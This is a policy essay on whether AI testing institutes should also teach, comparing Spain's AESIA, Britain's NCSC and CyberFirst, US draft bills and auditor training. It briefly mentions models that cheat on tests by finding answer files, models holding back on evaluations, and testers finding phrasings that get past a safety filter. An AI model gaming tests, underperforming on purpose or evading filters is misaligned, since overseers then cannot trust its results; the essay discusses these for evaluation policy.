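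Under the plan, AESIA would start with 23 people, only three of them in the outreach division: a head, a specialist and a secretary. The supervision division would also have three. With so few staff, a single request for help from a court could stop work on a public campaign.

The way AESIA planned to measure its own performance is a further problem. For training, the plan lists the number of attendees, the hours of training per person, the number of people still waiting and the average result of course assessments. For supervision, it lists the number of inspections, penalties and reports. AESIA could not tell from these figures whether its inspectors had missed a dangerous system. The statute also ties part of the managers' pay, and the staff bonus pool, to the agency's objectives. If the contract adopts these measures, AESIA's managers will face much the same incentives as the director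 in the earlier example, who cut the tests short to run more courses. The assessment results are the best measure on the list, if someone outside the department sets the assessments.

AESIA's education work has been modest so far. Spain's parliament authorised the agency in December 2021 and the government approved its statute in August 2023, but staff did not start work at its offices in A Coruña until February 2025. The city is far from Madrid, and according to the plan, many officials would need incentives to move there. In December 2025 the agency ran an online Christmas campaign with advice on AI in toys, shopping and travel (AESIA, 2025). In April 2026 the digital ministry presented the agency's ideas laboratory, where about thirty experts advise on AI's effects on women, children, disinformation and work (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2026).

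It makes sense for a regulator that knows which products cause trouble to run a Christmas campaign, but Spain does not leave training the population to AESIA. In August 2026 the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública presented AI literacy and "mass training" of citizens as part of the government's wider policy, and listed the creation of AESIA as a separate achievement.

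### What happened at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is a useful comparison because it faced the same choice about a similar subject and began a decade ago. It is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Its experts study threats and help organisations through serious attacks, and much of what they know is secret. It has also educated people in three ways, which have turned out differently.

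The first is public advice, which the NCSC writes itself. For instance, it recommends making passwords from three random words because they are easy to remember and hard to guess. It also asks people to forward suspicious emails, which it uses to find and remove fraudulent websites. Public education therefore helps the technical work, since people who learn to spot fake emails may report them. An AI testing institute could run a similar reporting service for scams that use cloned voices.

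The NCSC sets a standard for university degrees and certifies those that meet it. Universities design the courses, employ the lecturers and examine the students. The NCSC has to judge applications and keep the standard up to date, but it can influence thousands of students without teaching them. If a certified course is bad, the university is responsible for the teaching, but the NCSC is also responsible for having approved the course.

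The schools programme, CyberFirst, grew much larger than its original purpose required. It began in 2015 as a bursary to bring talented students into GCHQ and the NCSC. Students could take any degree, and received £4,000 a year, a place at a summer academy and a paid work placement. The organisers then added activities for younger people so that more would later apply for the bursary. By May 2024 CyberFirst included a competition for girls of 12 and 13, short courses for pupils from 11 to 17, an online game and a scheme to recognise good schools. It had reached more than 260,000 students in 2,500 schools, according to *Inspiring and equipping future talent* (2024), the UK government's public consultation on the programme's future.

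Contractors, eight regional partners and volunteers from companies did most of this teaching, while the NCSC assured the quality of the programme and let it use the NCSC name. The regional partner in Scotland was trying out a cheaper method, training schoolteachers to give one of the courses in ordinary lessons.

CyberFirst's results look good, but it is hard to tell how much the programme contributed to them. Of the 736 bursary students who had graduated, 642 (87 per cent) had found work in cyber security. But the scheme was selective, with 1,800 applicants for 100 places in the latest year, and many of these students would probably have done well anyway. Entries for A-level computer science, the school-leaving qualification, rose by 35 per cent in a year at schools that took part, against 12 per cent nationally, though a school that joins such a programme probably has a keen computing teacher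 already. The industry body techUK (2024) reported its members' view that the effect on the wider workforce is hard to measure, because CyberFirst reaches people years before they start work. The science ministry, DSIT, later overstated the evidence when it credited CyberFirst with "proven impact" in its *TechFirst* (2025) guidance.

By 2024 the programme no longer fitted the NCSC well. Most of the graduates worked for private companies, and only 3 per cent of advertised cyber security jobs were in the public sector, so an intelligence agency was spending public money on a recruitment programme that mainly served industry. The government could not find enough money to meet the demand. Companies were willing to pay, but the law made it difficult for a government programme to accept their money. Some regional partners had managed to accept it, including one in the North West that raised £360,000.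 The NCSC also struggled to license its course materials to other countries that wanted them. Finally, the government hoped to extend the programme to AI, quantum computing and other subjects outside the NCSC's expertise.

The consultation proposed to give CyberFirst to a new body outside government, which could accept donations and sell some of its materials. The NCSC would stay involved to check quality, and the government would eventually stop being the main funder. techUK replied that CyberFirst had arguably succeeded because of the NCSC's reputation and ability to bring people together, and because of government money and support. A new owner might not inherit these advantages.

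CyberFirst left the NCSC but stayed in government. In June 2025 the prime minister announced TechFirst, a £187 million skills programme under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The NCSC's *CyberFirst overview* explains that TechFirst is largely based on CyberFirst, and that DSIT would gradually take over the girls' competition and the bursary.

Some of the reasons given in 2024 support this outcome, since a ministry can cover more subjects than a cyber security agency and is better placed to win a large budget. The complaint that government ownership made it hard to raise money applies to a ministry too, though DSIT has since found a partial workaround. DSIT's *CyberFirst International* offers to license the brand to partners that teach abroad and asks them to show how 10 per cent of their revenue could support TechFirst.

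Nothing in the consultation suggests that CyberFirst had harmed the NCSC's technical work, so the case is weak evidence that teaching will crowd out testing. It is better evidence that a small, useful training programme can grow into something the agency has no special reason to run. The bursary helped GCHQ find recruits, and the NCSC knew what they needed to learn. But persuading 12-year-olds to study computing takes money, teachers and good relations with schools, and a ministry has more of all three than the NCSC does.

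Moving a programme to a ministry does not guarantee that it will stay there, either. The government broke up DSIT in July 2026, little more than a year after the announcement, so TechFirst had to change owners again.

### Which conditions favour each model

The table compares the five models for a government that wants both professional training and public education. Its comparisons are judgements based on how the models are set up, because no country has published a fair comparison of their results.

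| Model | Expertise | Reach | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow institute, with education elsewhere (Britain, United States, Canada, Australia) | High in the institute, but teachers may not get it | Wide, through schools, colleges and business programmes | Quick to expand existing courses, slow to add new findings | Clear for each programme, unclear for the handover |
| Host body that already trains people (Japan, South Korea) | High if testers help to write the material | Limited to the host's usual pupils | Quick for short courses, slower for examinations | One head answers for both tasks |
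| University (Singapore) | High for research, lower for secret or legal work | Small numbers, taught in depth | Quick for workshops, slow for degrees | Depends on the terms of the grant |
| Hub and spoke (India, France) | Broad, but scattered | Wide if the partners already teach | Slow when several partners must agree | Weak unless the hub controls some money |
| Single agency (Spain) | High on the law, limited by staff numbers elsewhere | Small without partners | Slow to set up, then quick to issue advice | Clear, but mostly within one ministry |

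A narrow institute makes most sense where testers are scarce and other departments already run good courses. Both are true of most rich countries with a frontier testing programme. The government should still pay for at least one person whose job is to turn test results into material teachers can use.

Placing an institute inside an existing body is attractive when that body already trains the people the government most wants to reach. Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency runs the national examinations for IT engineers. This is a strong reason to put an institute there if the aim is to teach engineers, but a poor one if the aim is to advise pensioners about fraud.

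A university suits a small country whose main shortage is researchers, especially if its institute develops testing methods more often than it tests secret models. A hub-and-spoke model suits a large country, or one whose experts already work in several strong institutions that would resist a merger. Such a country should give the hub a training budget from the start, because partners that go two years without one will have made other plans.

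A single agency is easiest to justify where a government has to build a regulator anyway and most of the training is for organisations that must obey the new law. The regulator knows what the law requires and which mistakes are common. It should separate its trainers from the staff who prepare fines, and promise in writing not to open an investigation because of questions asked on a course.

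## Writing the duty into law

The wording of the law determines whether an institute must teach, may teach, or has only a general aim that nobody can hold it to. Spain's decree for AESIA gives a named department a list of tasks. Members of the US Congress have been less definite. In 2026 they produced three texts that would give the American testing institute a legal basis, and each treats education differently.

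The April bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), is a package by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Jay Obernolte. MeriTalk's *Lieu, Obernolte Roll Out Legislative Package to Shape US AI Policy* counts more than 20 proposals in it, most of them unrelated to testing.

The committee bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), deals only with the institute. Obernolte and four colleagues introduced it on 18 June. The House science committee approved it 29–0 a week later, working from a replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026).

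The discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), is by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It covers far more than the institute and would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

| | April bill | Committee bill | Discussion draft |
|---|---|---|---|
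| Public understanding as a purpose | Yes | No | No |
| The institute's work | Five activities it "may" carry out | Seven duties, before amendments | 27 duties |
| Closest thing to teaching | Advice to federal agencies on managing risk | Staff exchanges with foreign institutes | Materials and meetings on how to evaluate AI |
| Company information | No government may use it to regulate the company | The same, and publication needs consent | The same, and publication needs consent |
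| Expires after | Six years | Five years | Three years |

None of the three appears to have become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) lists the April bill as waiting in committee, and Modern Action, another tracking site, lists the 29–0 vote as the last action on the committee bill. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that a separate bill in July took up the discussion draft's ideas on audits and transparency reports. St. George (2026) reported in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* that Congress was still debating AI regulation in mid-September, with no vote in prospect. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

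The texts are still worth studying because sponsors reuse wording. For example, the committee bill and the discussion draft have nearly identical paragraphs on staffing. Anyone who reintroduces any of the three texts will at least have to change the institute's name, since all three predate its renaming in October.

### A purpose is not a task

The April bill gives the institute four purposes. One is to "increase the understanding" of AI's safety and reliability problems, and of the remedies, among state, local and tribal governments, universities, companies and the public. No other clause about the institute in the three texts makes public understanding a goal.

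The bill then lists what the institute may do: evaluate AI systems, research how to measure them, support federal agencies, work with international bodies and coordinate federal research. The list doesn't mention courses, guides or public warnings. Because it opens with "may include", the institute could add teaching, but no rule requires it to. If a member of Congress complained about the lack of teaching, the director could reply that every published test increases understanding.

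Naming training as a purpose in the law is somewhat useful even if the law assigns no training task, because a director can cite it to show that teaching is within the mandate and to justify a training budget. But when staff are short, compulsory work comes first. The April bill requires the director to support research on AI risks, for instance, and to assess how AI could threaten the economy or national security.

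The committee bill drops the purpose and makes the institute's duties compulsory. The director must test models, improve security measures, support NIST's work on standards, find out whether companies adopt those standards, and follow AI's progress at home and in rival countries. A determined director could interpret these duties to include teaching. A course might help companies adopt a testing standard, and a shortage of trained testers is surely one of the "barriers" to adoption that the director must assess. But this interpretation stretches the text somewhat, and the next director may read the bill differently.

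The House Science Committee could have made the duty clearer when it amended the replacement text. It says it adopted three changes, which concerned standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their answers, and AI that does AI research.

An earlier change probably affects education more. The U.S. House of Representatives draft of 16 June required the institute to publish standards, guidelines and best practices after consulting AI developers. The text that went to the committee six days later left this duty out. NIST's laboratories may well publish the same material, but universities and private trainers, who need such guidelines to build courses, could no longer count on the institute to do it.

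The discussion draft comes closest to a real training duty. The director would have to produce materials that help federal agencies run their own evaluations, and hold meetings twice a year where agencies and companies share what they know about building evaluations. The director and the Secretary of Labor would also list occupations to prioritize for AI training. Each duty results in a document or an event, so Congress could check whether the institute had fulfilled it.

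These duties are at most four of the 27 items on the list. The same director would also have to license outside auditors, develop ways to detect fake images, examine the supply of computer chips and study how AI could help combat fraud. A law can make all 27 compulsory, but the director still has to decide which to do well. Biber's history of the Forest Service suggests that the choice will depend on what Congress can measure and what it rewards.

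"Shall" is also a weak word when what follows it is vague. Section 601 of the April bill is headed "AI literacy efforts of the AI Task Force" in the U.S. Congress print, but it places the duty on the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research and science education. The NSF's director "shall" give two existing teaching programmes "general support" in line with the recommendations already made by the task force, which was a group of House members. It is hard to see how anyone could prove that the director had failed to do so.

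Under Section 621, the NSF's director "may" fund universities and non-profit organisations to develop AI literacy lessons for schools, train teachers and design ways to assess what pupils know. If Congress provides the money, this optional power will probably produce more teaching than the compulsory "general support", because an official could turn it into a call for proposals immediately.

### Naming the people to teach

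The April bill's purpose groups governments, universities, companies and the public together, although they need very different teaching. Section 301 of the same bill is better because it specifies who should be trained and in what. It requires NIST's director to "recommend training on standards and guidelines" for every agency responsible for buying AI. However, the director could comply with a short memo. If Congress replaced "recommend" with "provide", the section would create a training programme, which Congress would have to fund.

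The April bill would also encourage training without asking NIST to teach. An employer could claim a tax credit for half the cost of an employee's cybersecurity qualification, up to $5,000 a year, if the qualification matched a job in the framework published by NICE, NIST's cybersecurity skills office. Congress could offer the same credit for AI testing qualifications once NIST had described the job.

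Another bill, the Workforce for AI Trust Act, would direct NIST to describe the tasks, knowledge and skills that AI work requires. It would also direct the NSF to support fellowships, workshops and practical training for people who will build, evaluate and govern AI. The House Science Committee approved the bill by 35 votes to 0 at the same meeting, along with two other education bills, including one on AI literacy in schools. Both of those bills assign the work to the NSF. The discussion draft also puts education in a separate part and makes the NSF responsible for AI education in schools.

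The committee considered education when it wrote the institute's duties, and preferred to have the institute test AI and others teach about it. But it did not provide for the institute to pass on what it learns to those who teach. The committee bill requires the institute's director to consult the White House science office, the departments of energy, defence and homeland security, and the intelligence agencies. The director may add other agencies, but the NSF is not on the list. One more line in the bill could give the NSF, which funds AI courses, a right to hear from the institute.

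The committee bill's staffing provisions also limit who can be trained through exchanges. The institute may take part in "talent exchanges" only with similar institutes abroad, excluding those in countries that US law treats as adversaries. A tester who spends six months at the British institute will learn a lot, as will a British colleague who comes to the US institute, but the clause does not cover engineers at American auditing firms.

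Each year the Secretary of Commerce must also report on gaps in the institute's staff, with recommendations that may include fellowships and temporary postings from other departments or from outside government. The aim is recruitment, but a university researcher who returns to campus after a year's fellowship at the institute has also had about the best training in AI testing available. The report does not have to cover the wider shortage of testers, so a drafter who wanted Congress to act on that shortage would need to add that requirement.

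The bill lets the department hire no more than 15 technical experts under special pay rules, which gives the institute another reason to be careful with its experts' time. Roll Call reported that Obernolte proposed removing the limit but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right number.

### What the institute could teach from its own tests

The committee bill's confidentiality clause would keep some of what the testers learn out of their courses. It applies to information that a "covered entity" gives the institute for its work. A covered entity is any organisation that has shown it can develop or evaluate the AI systems in question, so the term includes outside evaluators as well as AI companies.

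The clause exempts the information from the Freedom of Information Act, under which people can request government records. It also forbids the institute to make the information public without the entity's consent, and prevents every level of government from using the information to regulate the entity's related activities.

This protection gives companies a reason to volunteer their models. The bill also allows the director to publish evaluations, but it does not explain how to distinguish the company's information from the institute's own findings.

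Suppose a developer lends the institute an unreleased model and a description of its safety filter. The testers find a way of phrasing requests that gets past the filter, and they want to use the case in a workshop. The table gives a plausible reading of what they could teach, though a court might set different limits.

| Material for the workshop | Could the testers use it? |
|---|---|
| Their general method of searching for such phrasings | Yes, because they developed it |
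| The same test on an open-weight model they downloaded | Yes, because no company gave them anything |
| The same test on the developer's product after release, using an ordinary account | Probably |
| The result for the unreleased model | Unclear, because the testers found the weakness but needed the developer's model to do it |
| The description of the filter | Only with the developer's consent |

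The bill also leaves open what "public" means. A closed workshop for thirty outside evaluators is not open to the general public, but some of the evaluators may work for the developer's competitors, so a cautious government lawyer would tell the testers to leave the unreleased model out. The testers could still teach a good workshop using open-weight models, but it would lack the newest examples, which only they can offer.

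In a course for regulators, the institute could describe the filter to officials from another department without making it public. But if one of those officials later investigated the developer, the company could argue that the investigation used protected information. The official would then have to show that the evidence came from elsewhere. Some regulators might decide it was safer not to attend, so their courses should use published cases.

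The April bill forbids only the regulatory use of company information and does not restrict publication. The institute would be freer to teach, subject to other laws on trade secrets, but companies might share less with it.

The law can protect companies' confidential information and still let the institute use its work in teaching. It could state that the protection does not cover the institute's own methods, or results that reveal nothing the developer supplied in confidence. The institute could also ask for consent to teach from a company's case when it signs the testing agreement, because the company is more likely to agree before it knows whether the results are embarrassing.

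### Duplication, reports and expiry dates

Both the April bill and the committee bill direct the institute to avoid "unnecessary" duplication, but only of AI work elsewhere in NIST. A clause on teaching should also cover universities and private trainers, who are the most likely to offer the same course. It should keep the word "unnecessary", because without it any college with a module on AI safety could demand that the institute close its workshop, even if the module did not cover how to run a test.

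All three texts require a yearly report to Congress on the institute's goals, priorities and measures of success. None specifies the measures, so a director whose institute taught courses could report only attendance. The law should require evidence of what people learned and a list of tests the institute postponed or shortened in order to teach.

Drafters should also check that a reporting duty cites the right provision. The discussion draft calls for a report on "strategic bottlenecks" identified under a specific paragraph of the director's duties. That paragraph covers testing AI with allied countries and does not mention bottlenecks. Presumably somebody reordered the list and did not update the reference.

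The expiry dates apply to the institute's whole legal basis. Three years, as in the discussion draft, is very short for a training programme. The institute would spend the first months appointing a director and hiring staff, and by the third year it would be asking Congress to renew the law. It would then be tempted to cite full classrooms as a reason for renewal. It would be better to give the institute a long or permanent legal basis and let only its teaching power expire. Congress would then have to consider regularly whether a university could take over the courses, and the institute's testing work would not depend on the decision.

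### Duties on ministers and employers

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, separates testing from education more clearly than the American texts do. Article 12 allows the science minister to operate an AI safety institute and lists its work, which includes analysing risks, researching evaluation methods and cooperating with other countries. Teaching is not on the list, though the government can add safety tasks by decree. Article 21 makes the minister responsible for policies to train AI specialists, and Article 29 requires the government to plan education and publicity on safe and trustworthy AI.

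Under the Korean law, parliament knows which minister to question about training. This is a clear advantage over the April bill, which states a purpose but makes no one responsible for it. As often happens when education and testing are handled separately, the Korean articles on education do not require anyone to use the safety institute's findings. However, the same minister is responsible for both the institute and the training of specialists, and could fix this with an instruction, without a new law.

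The European Union put its main duty on employers. Article 4 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, covers companies that supply AI systems and organisations that use them. They must do their best to ensure that their staff, and others who operate AI on their behalf, have a sufficient level of AI literacy, given what those people already know and how they will use the system. The article covers a very large number of workers and does not require testing institutes to teach anyone. But it does not define a sufficient level or require a test, so a careless employer can buy a short online course and do nothing more.

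In November 2025 the European Commission proposed weakening this duty through the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Article 4 would no longer oblige organisations to improve AI literacy. Instead, the Commission and national governments would encourage them to do so. The two versions describe literacy in similar terms, but under the Commission's version an employer could ignore the encouragement without breaking the law. The European Parliament and national governments can amend such proposals, so anyone who wants to borrow from Article 4 should first check the current consolidated text to see whether employers still have a duty.

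### A model clause

The following clause is for a government with a small testing institute and other bodies that can teach the basics. The legislature would set the numbers in square brackets.

> (1) The Institute shall, at least twice a year, brief officials who buy or regulate AI systems on how to interpret its evaluations. (2) Where the Institute finds a weakness in an AI system that members of the public can protect themselves against, it shall publish a plain-language warning as soon as it safely can. (3) The Institute may teach evaluation methods to outside evaluators where no other body offers equivalent training, but shall spend no more than [1] per cent of its technical staff's time on this. (4) For these purposes the Institute may use its own methods, and any result that does not reveal information a developer supplied in confidence. (5) The Institute shall report each year on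 whom it taught, what an independent assessor found they had learned, and which evaluations it postponed or shortened as a result. (6) Subsection (3) expires after [three] years unless the legislature renews it.

- **"Shall, at least twice a year, brief officials"** creates a duty with a named audience and a minimum that anyone can check.
- **"Can protect themselves against"** limits warnings to those that people can use. A flaw that only the developer can repair should go to the developer.
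- **"As soon as it can do so safely"** gives the developer time to fix a weakness that criminals could exploit, but does not let the institute stay silent for good.
- **"May teach"** leaves the director free to cancel a workshop when an important model arrives for testing.
- **"Equivalent training"** prevents real duplication without letting a loosely related course block the institute's own.
- **"[1] per cent"** protects the tests. If 100 technical staff each work 45 weeks a year, it comes to 45 staff-weeks, enough for four workshops that take ten staff-weeks each.
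- **"Any result that does not reveal"** settles the doubt about unreleased models. The testers may teach what they found, provided they leave out the developer's secrets.
- **"Independent assessor"** stops the institute from marking its own teaching.
- **"Postponed or shortened"** shows the legislature what the teaching cost in tests.
- **"Expires"** applies only to the workshops, so the briefings, the warnings and the institute itself continue.

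## Training officials, researchers and outside evaluators

Officials, researchers and outside evaluators need different courses because their work differs. Officials mostly have to judge other people's tests, researchers may have to invent new ones, and outside evaluators have to run a test well enough that people who never saw it can rely on the result.

### Officials and regulators

Most officials need a day or two of practice in reading test reports. Suppose a department is choosing between two AI systems that scored 60 and 66 per cent on a set of 50 tasks, a difference of three tasks. With 50 other tasks of the same kind, either score could easily have been six or seven points higher or lower, so the difference is not a good reason to prefer the higher-scoring system. An official who knows this will ask for a test with more tasks or choose on price.

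Officials also need to know that a failed attack may prove little. Before relying on such a result, an official should ask what tools and how much time the testers gave the model, how many times they repeated the attempt, and whether they tested the version the department would buy.

A good way to teach this is to give the class two reports on the same product, one with planted mistakes, and ask them to decide whether to buy it. The institute can reuse the exercise many times with only occasional updates to the reports. Informing policymakers is already one of the AI Security Institute's main tasks, so such a course would be a small extension of its work.

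Technical specialists at a regulator need more advanced training, and secondment suits them best. Someone from a medical regulator who spends six months at the institute can help set up tests, see why some of them fail and learn how much judgement goes into a score. If a tester supervises her for one day a week, this takes about 26 days of staff time, and she should be doing useful work for the institute after the first month or two. The institute can also second a tester to the regulator for three months. It would lose about 55 working days, but he could advise a whole team on real cases, and he would come back knowing which parts of the institute's reports regulators misread.

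The American bills' ban on using a company's own information to regulate it would make secondments riskier, because a specialist who has read a developer's confidential files will remember them when she returns to her regulator. The regulator should send someone who does not investigate AI developers, or the institute should give the specialist only open-weight models to test.

### Researchers and students

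The British institute's most useful teaching tool for researchers is probably Inspect, the testing software it released in May 2024 for anyone to use and change.

A test in Inspect has three parts. The dataset contains the tasks, usually with the correct answers. The solver controls how the model works on each task, including its instructions, the tools it can use and the number of attempts. The scorer checks each answer, for instance by comparing it with the correct one or by having another model grade it. Inspect can run the model's commands in a sealed-off environment, and it keeps a log of every step.

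Because the parts are separate, a student can change one and see what happens. She might run 50 hacking tasks on a model that can only write text, then give the same model a command line, then allow it three times as many steps. If the score rises from 20 to 45 per cent, she has learned that the first result reflected her set-up more than the model's ability. Then she can read the logs. Some of the failures will be due to faulty tasks that no model could have solved. Some of the successes may be cheating, such as finding the file with the answers. People learn to notice these things much better by reading a lot of logs than by attending a lecture.

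The institute also helped create Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests that researchers have rebuilt in the software. Rebuilding a published test is a good exercise for newcomers, who can compare their scores with the published ones and investigate any difference. Other contributors then review their code. The institute's staff have to maintain the software and the collection, but they need much of this for their own work, and an extra student adds almost nothing to their workload.

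Free software mostly helps people who can already program and have a supervisor to ask. It does little to help with the hardest part of testing, which is deciding what to test. Grants and fellowships are better for that because they pay someone to work on one problem for months or years. The British institute and its partners launched the Alignment Project in July 2025, offering grants of £50,000 to £1 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. A grant of that size can pay for several doctoral students, and the university supervises them. An institute that wants more testers could favour proposals that include students and ask grant-holders to release their tests in a form that others can run.

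Newer institutes have trained their own staff in a similar way, by testing the same models together. In 2025 members of the international network ran safety tests in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi, with Singapore coordinating. In such exercises, each team learns where its methods differ from the others', for example when two groups disagree about whether the same answer is harmful. The exercises take staff time, but they give the institutes test results as well as training.

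### Why demand for outside evaluators is rising

Outside evaluators have the strongest claim on an institute's teaching time because demand for them has grown very quickly. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The six American companies promised, among other things, to have outsiders check their safety controls.

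According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies agreed in December that each would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and aim for an independent board committee to review compliance by the end of January. The promises are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract with a firm that has not yet found the staff for the audit.

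Anthropic has described in the most detail what its evaluators will do. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, nearly the same access as its employees. METR will publish its assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators who know how tests of frontier models go wrong and who hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

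The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require every frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire a licensed auditor within a year of the law's passing. The auditor could see unredacted records and talk to staff, and would report every six months on whether the company was following its own safety plan and whether the plan was good enough. The American testing institute would set the auditors' qualifications and issue the licences, but the draft does not assign anyone to train auditors.

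If six companies each needed two audits a year, and each audit took ten people three months, the work would total 360 person-months a year, enough to keep 30 people busy full time. METR, one of the best-known outside evaluators, had only 35 staff in August 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider interview. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said in the interview that it could raise enough money to grow but could not find enough people, even with salaries of up to $503,000.

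This is good evidence that training would help, since more money alone has not solved the problem. It also suggests that the institute could lose its own testers, who could earn far more by joining the evaluators they teach.

AI companies are starting to pay for more evaluation capacity. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that the two firms each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. No testing institute's workshops can match that investment, and a government might reasonably ask whether it still needs to run any. The best reason to run them is that they are independent of the companies. If most evaluators train on projects that AI companies pay for, they may also learn those companies' views about which risks matter and how much testing is enough. An institute can offer a few courses and publish the materials without that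 influence.

### What outside evaluators need to learn

The new evaluators will come from AI research and auditing. Researchers know how models behave and how to attack them, while auditors know how to collect evidence, check whether a company follows its own rules and write a report that others can rely on. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that neither background qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and so stands to gain from high entry requirements, but the point seems right.

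*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for auditing on the grounds that many facts about a company's safeguards are confidential and take an expert to interpret. Outsiders therefore need someone who can examine the private evidence and publish a conclusion they can trust. This work requires both the technical skill to tell when a model is holding back on a test and the auditing skill to document evidence.

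A five-day workshop could teach the two groups together. Twenty people would work in five teams of mixed backgrounds. Each team would get an open-weight model, a set of safety claims by an invented company, and four days to check them. The teachers would have weakened one of the safeguards beforehand. On the last day, someone playing the company's lawyer would dispute the findings and press the team to leave the worst one out of its report, since real evaluators will face the same pressure. The workshop would not require any company's secrets, which would avoid the confidentiality problems in the American bills.

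Such a workshop could not fully prepare people for an arrangement like Anthropic's, in which evaluators work inside the company, observe its decisions and question its staff. The company says that no standards exist yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report. Until such standards exist, teachers can discuss the problem with a class but have no agreed method to teach.

### The difference between teaching, certification and accreditation

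An engineer who attends the workshop has received training. If she then passes an exam that requires her to find a hidden weakness in an unfamiliar model, the examiner can certify her, which means formally stating that she has shown a defined competence. Her employer may also want accreditation, a formal statement that the firm as a whole is competent. To get it, the firm would have to show that it has enough qualified people, keeps its evidence in order and refuses work where it has a conflict of interest. A firm of excellent testers can still fail the last requirement, for instance by auditing a safeguard it helped design.

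The licence in the American discussion draft is a form of accreditation with legal force, because large developers could use only licensed firms. To get a licence, a firm would have to prove its independence from the AI industry and explain how it would keep its methods up to date. It would lose the licence if changes in technology made those methods obsolete. This rule is sensible for AI, and firms would have to retrain their staff regularly to comply.

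The White House accord, by contrast, does not require accreditation or certification. Desai complains that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment or what independence means, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

A testing institute that teaches evaluators, certifies them and accredits the firms that employ them has a conflict of interest, even though combining the jobs may seem efficient because the institute knows the subject best. Suppose it teaches 20 engineers, certifies 19 of them and accredits a firm that employs eight. A year later the firm declares a model safe, and within a week criminals find a serious weakness in it. The institute ought to ask whether the firm deserves its accreditation. But if the engineers missed the weakness because the course never covered it, admitting this would embarrass the institute over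 both its teaching and its accreditation of the firm, so its director would have a strong reason to blame bad luck instead.

Combining training with accreditation would also distort the market, because firms would send staff on the institute's course to please the body that accredits them, even if a university taught the subject better. If every evaluator learns the same methods from the same teachers, they are likely to miss the same things. The institute also tests the models, so an accredited firm might hesitate to publish a finding that contradicted the institute's own.

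Older professions have rules for organisations that both train and certify people. ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for bodies that certify people, treats this combination as a threat to impartiality and allows it only with safeguards, such as keeping teachers from examining people they have recently taught. ISO/IEC 17011, the equivalent standard for accreditation bodies, is stricter and forbids them to offer the services they accredit others to provide.

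Most countries already have an accreditation body. Britain has the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, and NIST has accredited testing laboratories for decades through a separate programme. A testing institute could help such a body by describing what a competent evaluator can do and lending it an expert for an inspection. It could also supply exam tasks to whoever certifies evaluators. If it runs workshops, it should issue dated, ungraded statements of attendance that are hard to present as proof of skill.

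Under the American discussion draft, the institute would hold much of this power even if it ran no course, because it would read the licensed firms' reports and punish the bad ones. Its independence is already in question. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that a White House office had asked the institute's staff to report to it informally. People will trust an auditor's licence less if they suspect that politicians influence who gets one.

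### Plans for a profession in Britain and South Korea

Britain is trying to build the AI assurance profession first and leave accreditation for later. Assurance covers audits, tests and other checks on AI systems. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published by the government department DSIT in September 2025, considers three ways of raising quality: certifying or registering the people who do the work, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting their firms.

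ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* says the government thought it had to act because firms already selling AI assurance had trouble finding skilled staff, getting information from AI developers and keeping up with the technology. DSIT chose to start with people because, according to the law firm Wiggin (2025), it judged the market too "nascent" for general requirements that could be used to certify organisations. This seems the right order, because a profession can start agreeing on skills and ethics before there are settled methods for an accreditor to inspect.

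The government has since set up a consortium. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists its first tasks as a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills that assurance requires, and a study of what information evaluators need from companies. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads on professional standards. techUK's *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step* explains that the National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute lead on measurement and new methods. The AI Security Institute therefore contributes its knowledge of testing and leaves qualifications to BCS, which has experience of certification.

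Progress has been slow. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* describes the first year's output as recommendations, and the group is still considering whether to have certification or registration. A register might list anyone who accepts the code of ethics and has relevant experience, but certification would require someone to write an exam. techUK's *One year on* reports that a government fund for new assurance methods was opening for applications by the roadmap's first anniversary. But DSIT, which started the project, no longer exists, and the department that inherits the recommendations may have other plans.

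BCS cites an estimate that AI assurance added £1.01 billion to the British economy in 2024 and could add £18.8 billion by 2035 if the barriers to AI adoption fall. Much of that work is likely to concern ordinary business software, such as a system that sorts job applications, rather than frontier models. The skills overlap, but an evaluator who can check a recruitment tool for bias may not know how to measure a model's ability to carry out a cyberattack. The consortium should probably define separate specialisms, as medicine does.

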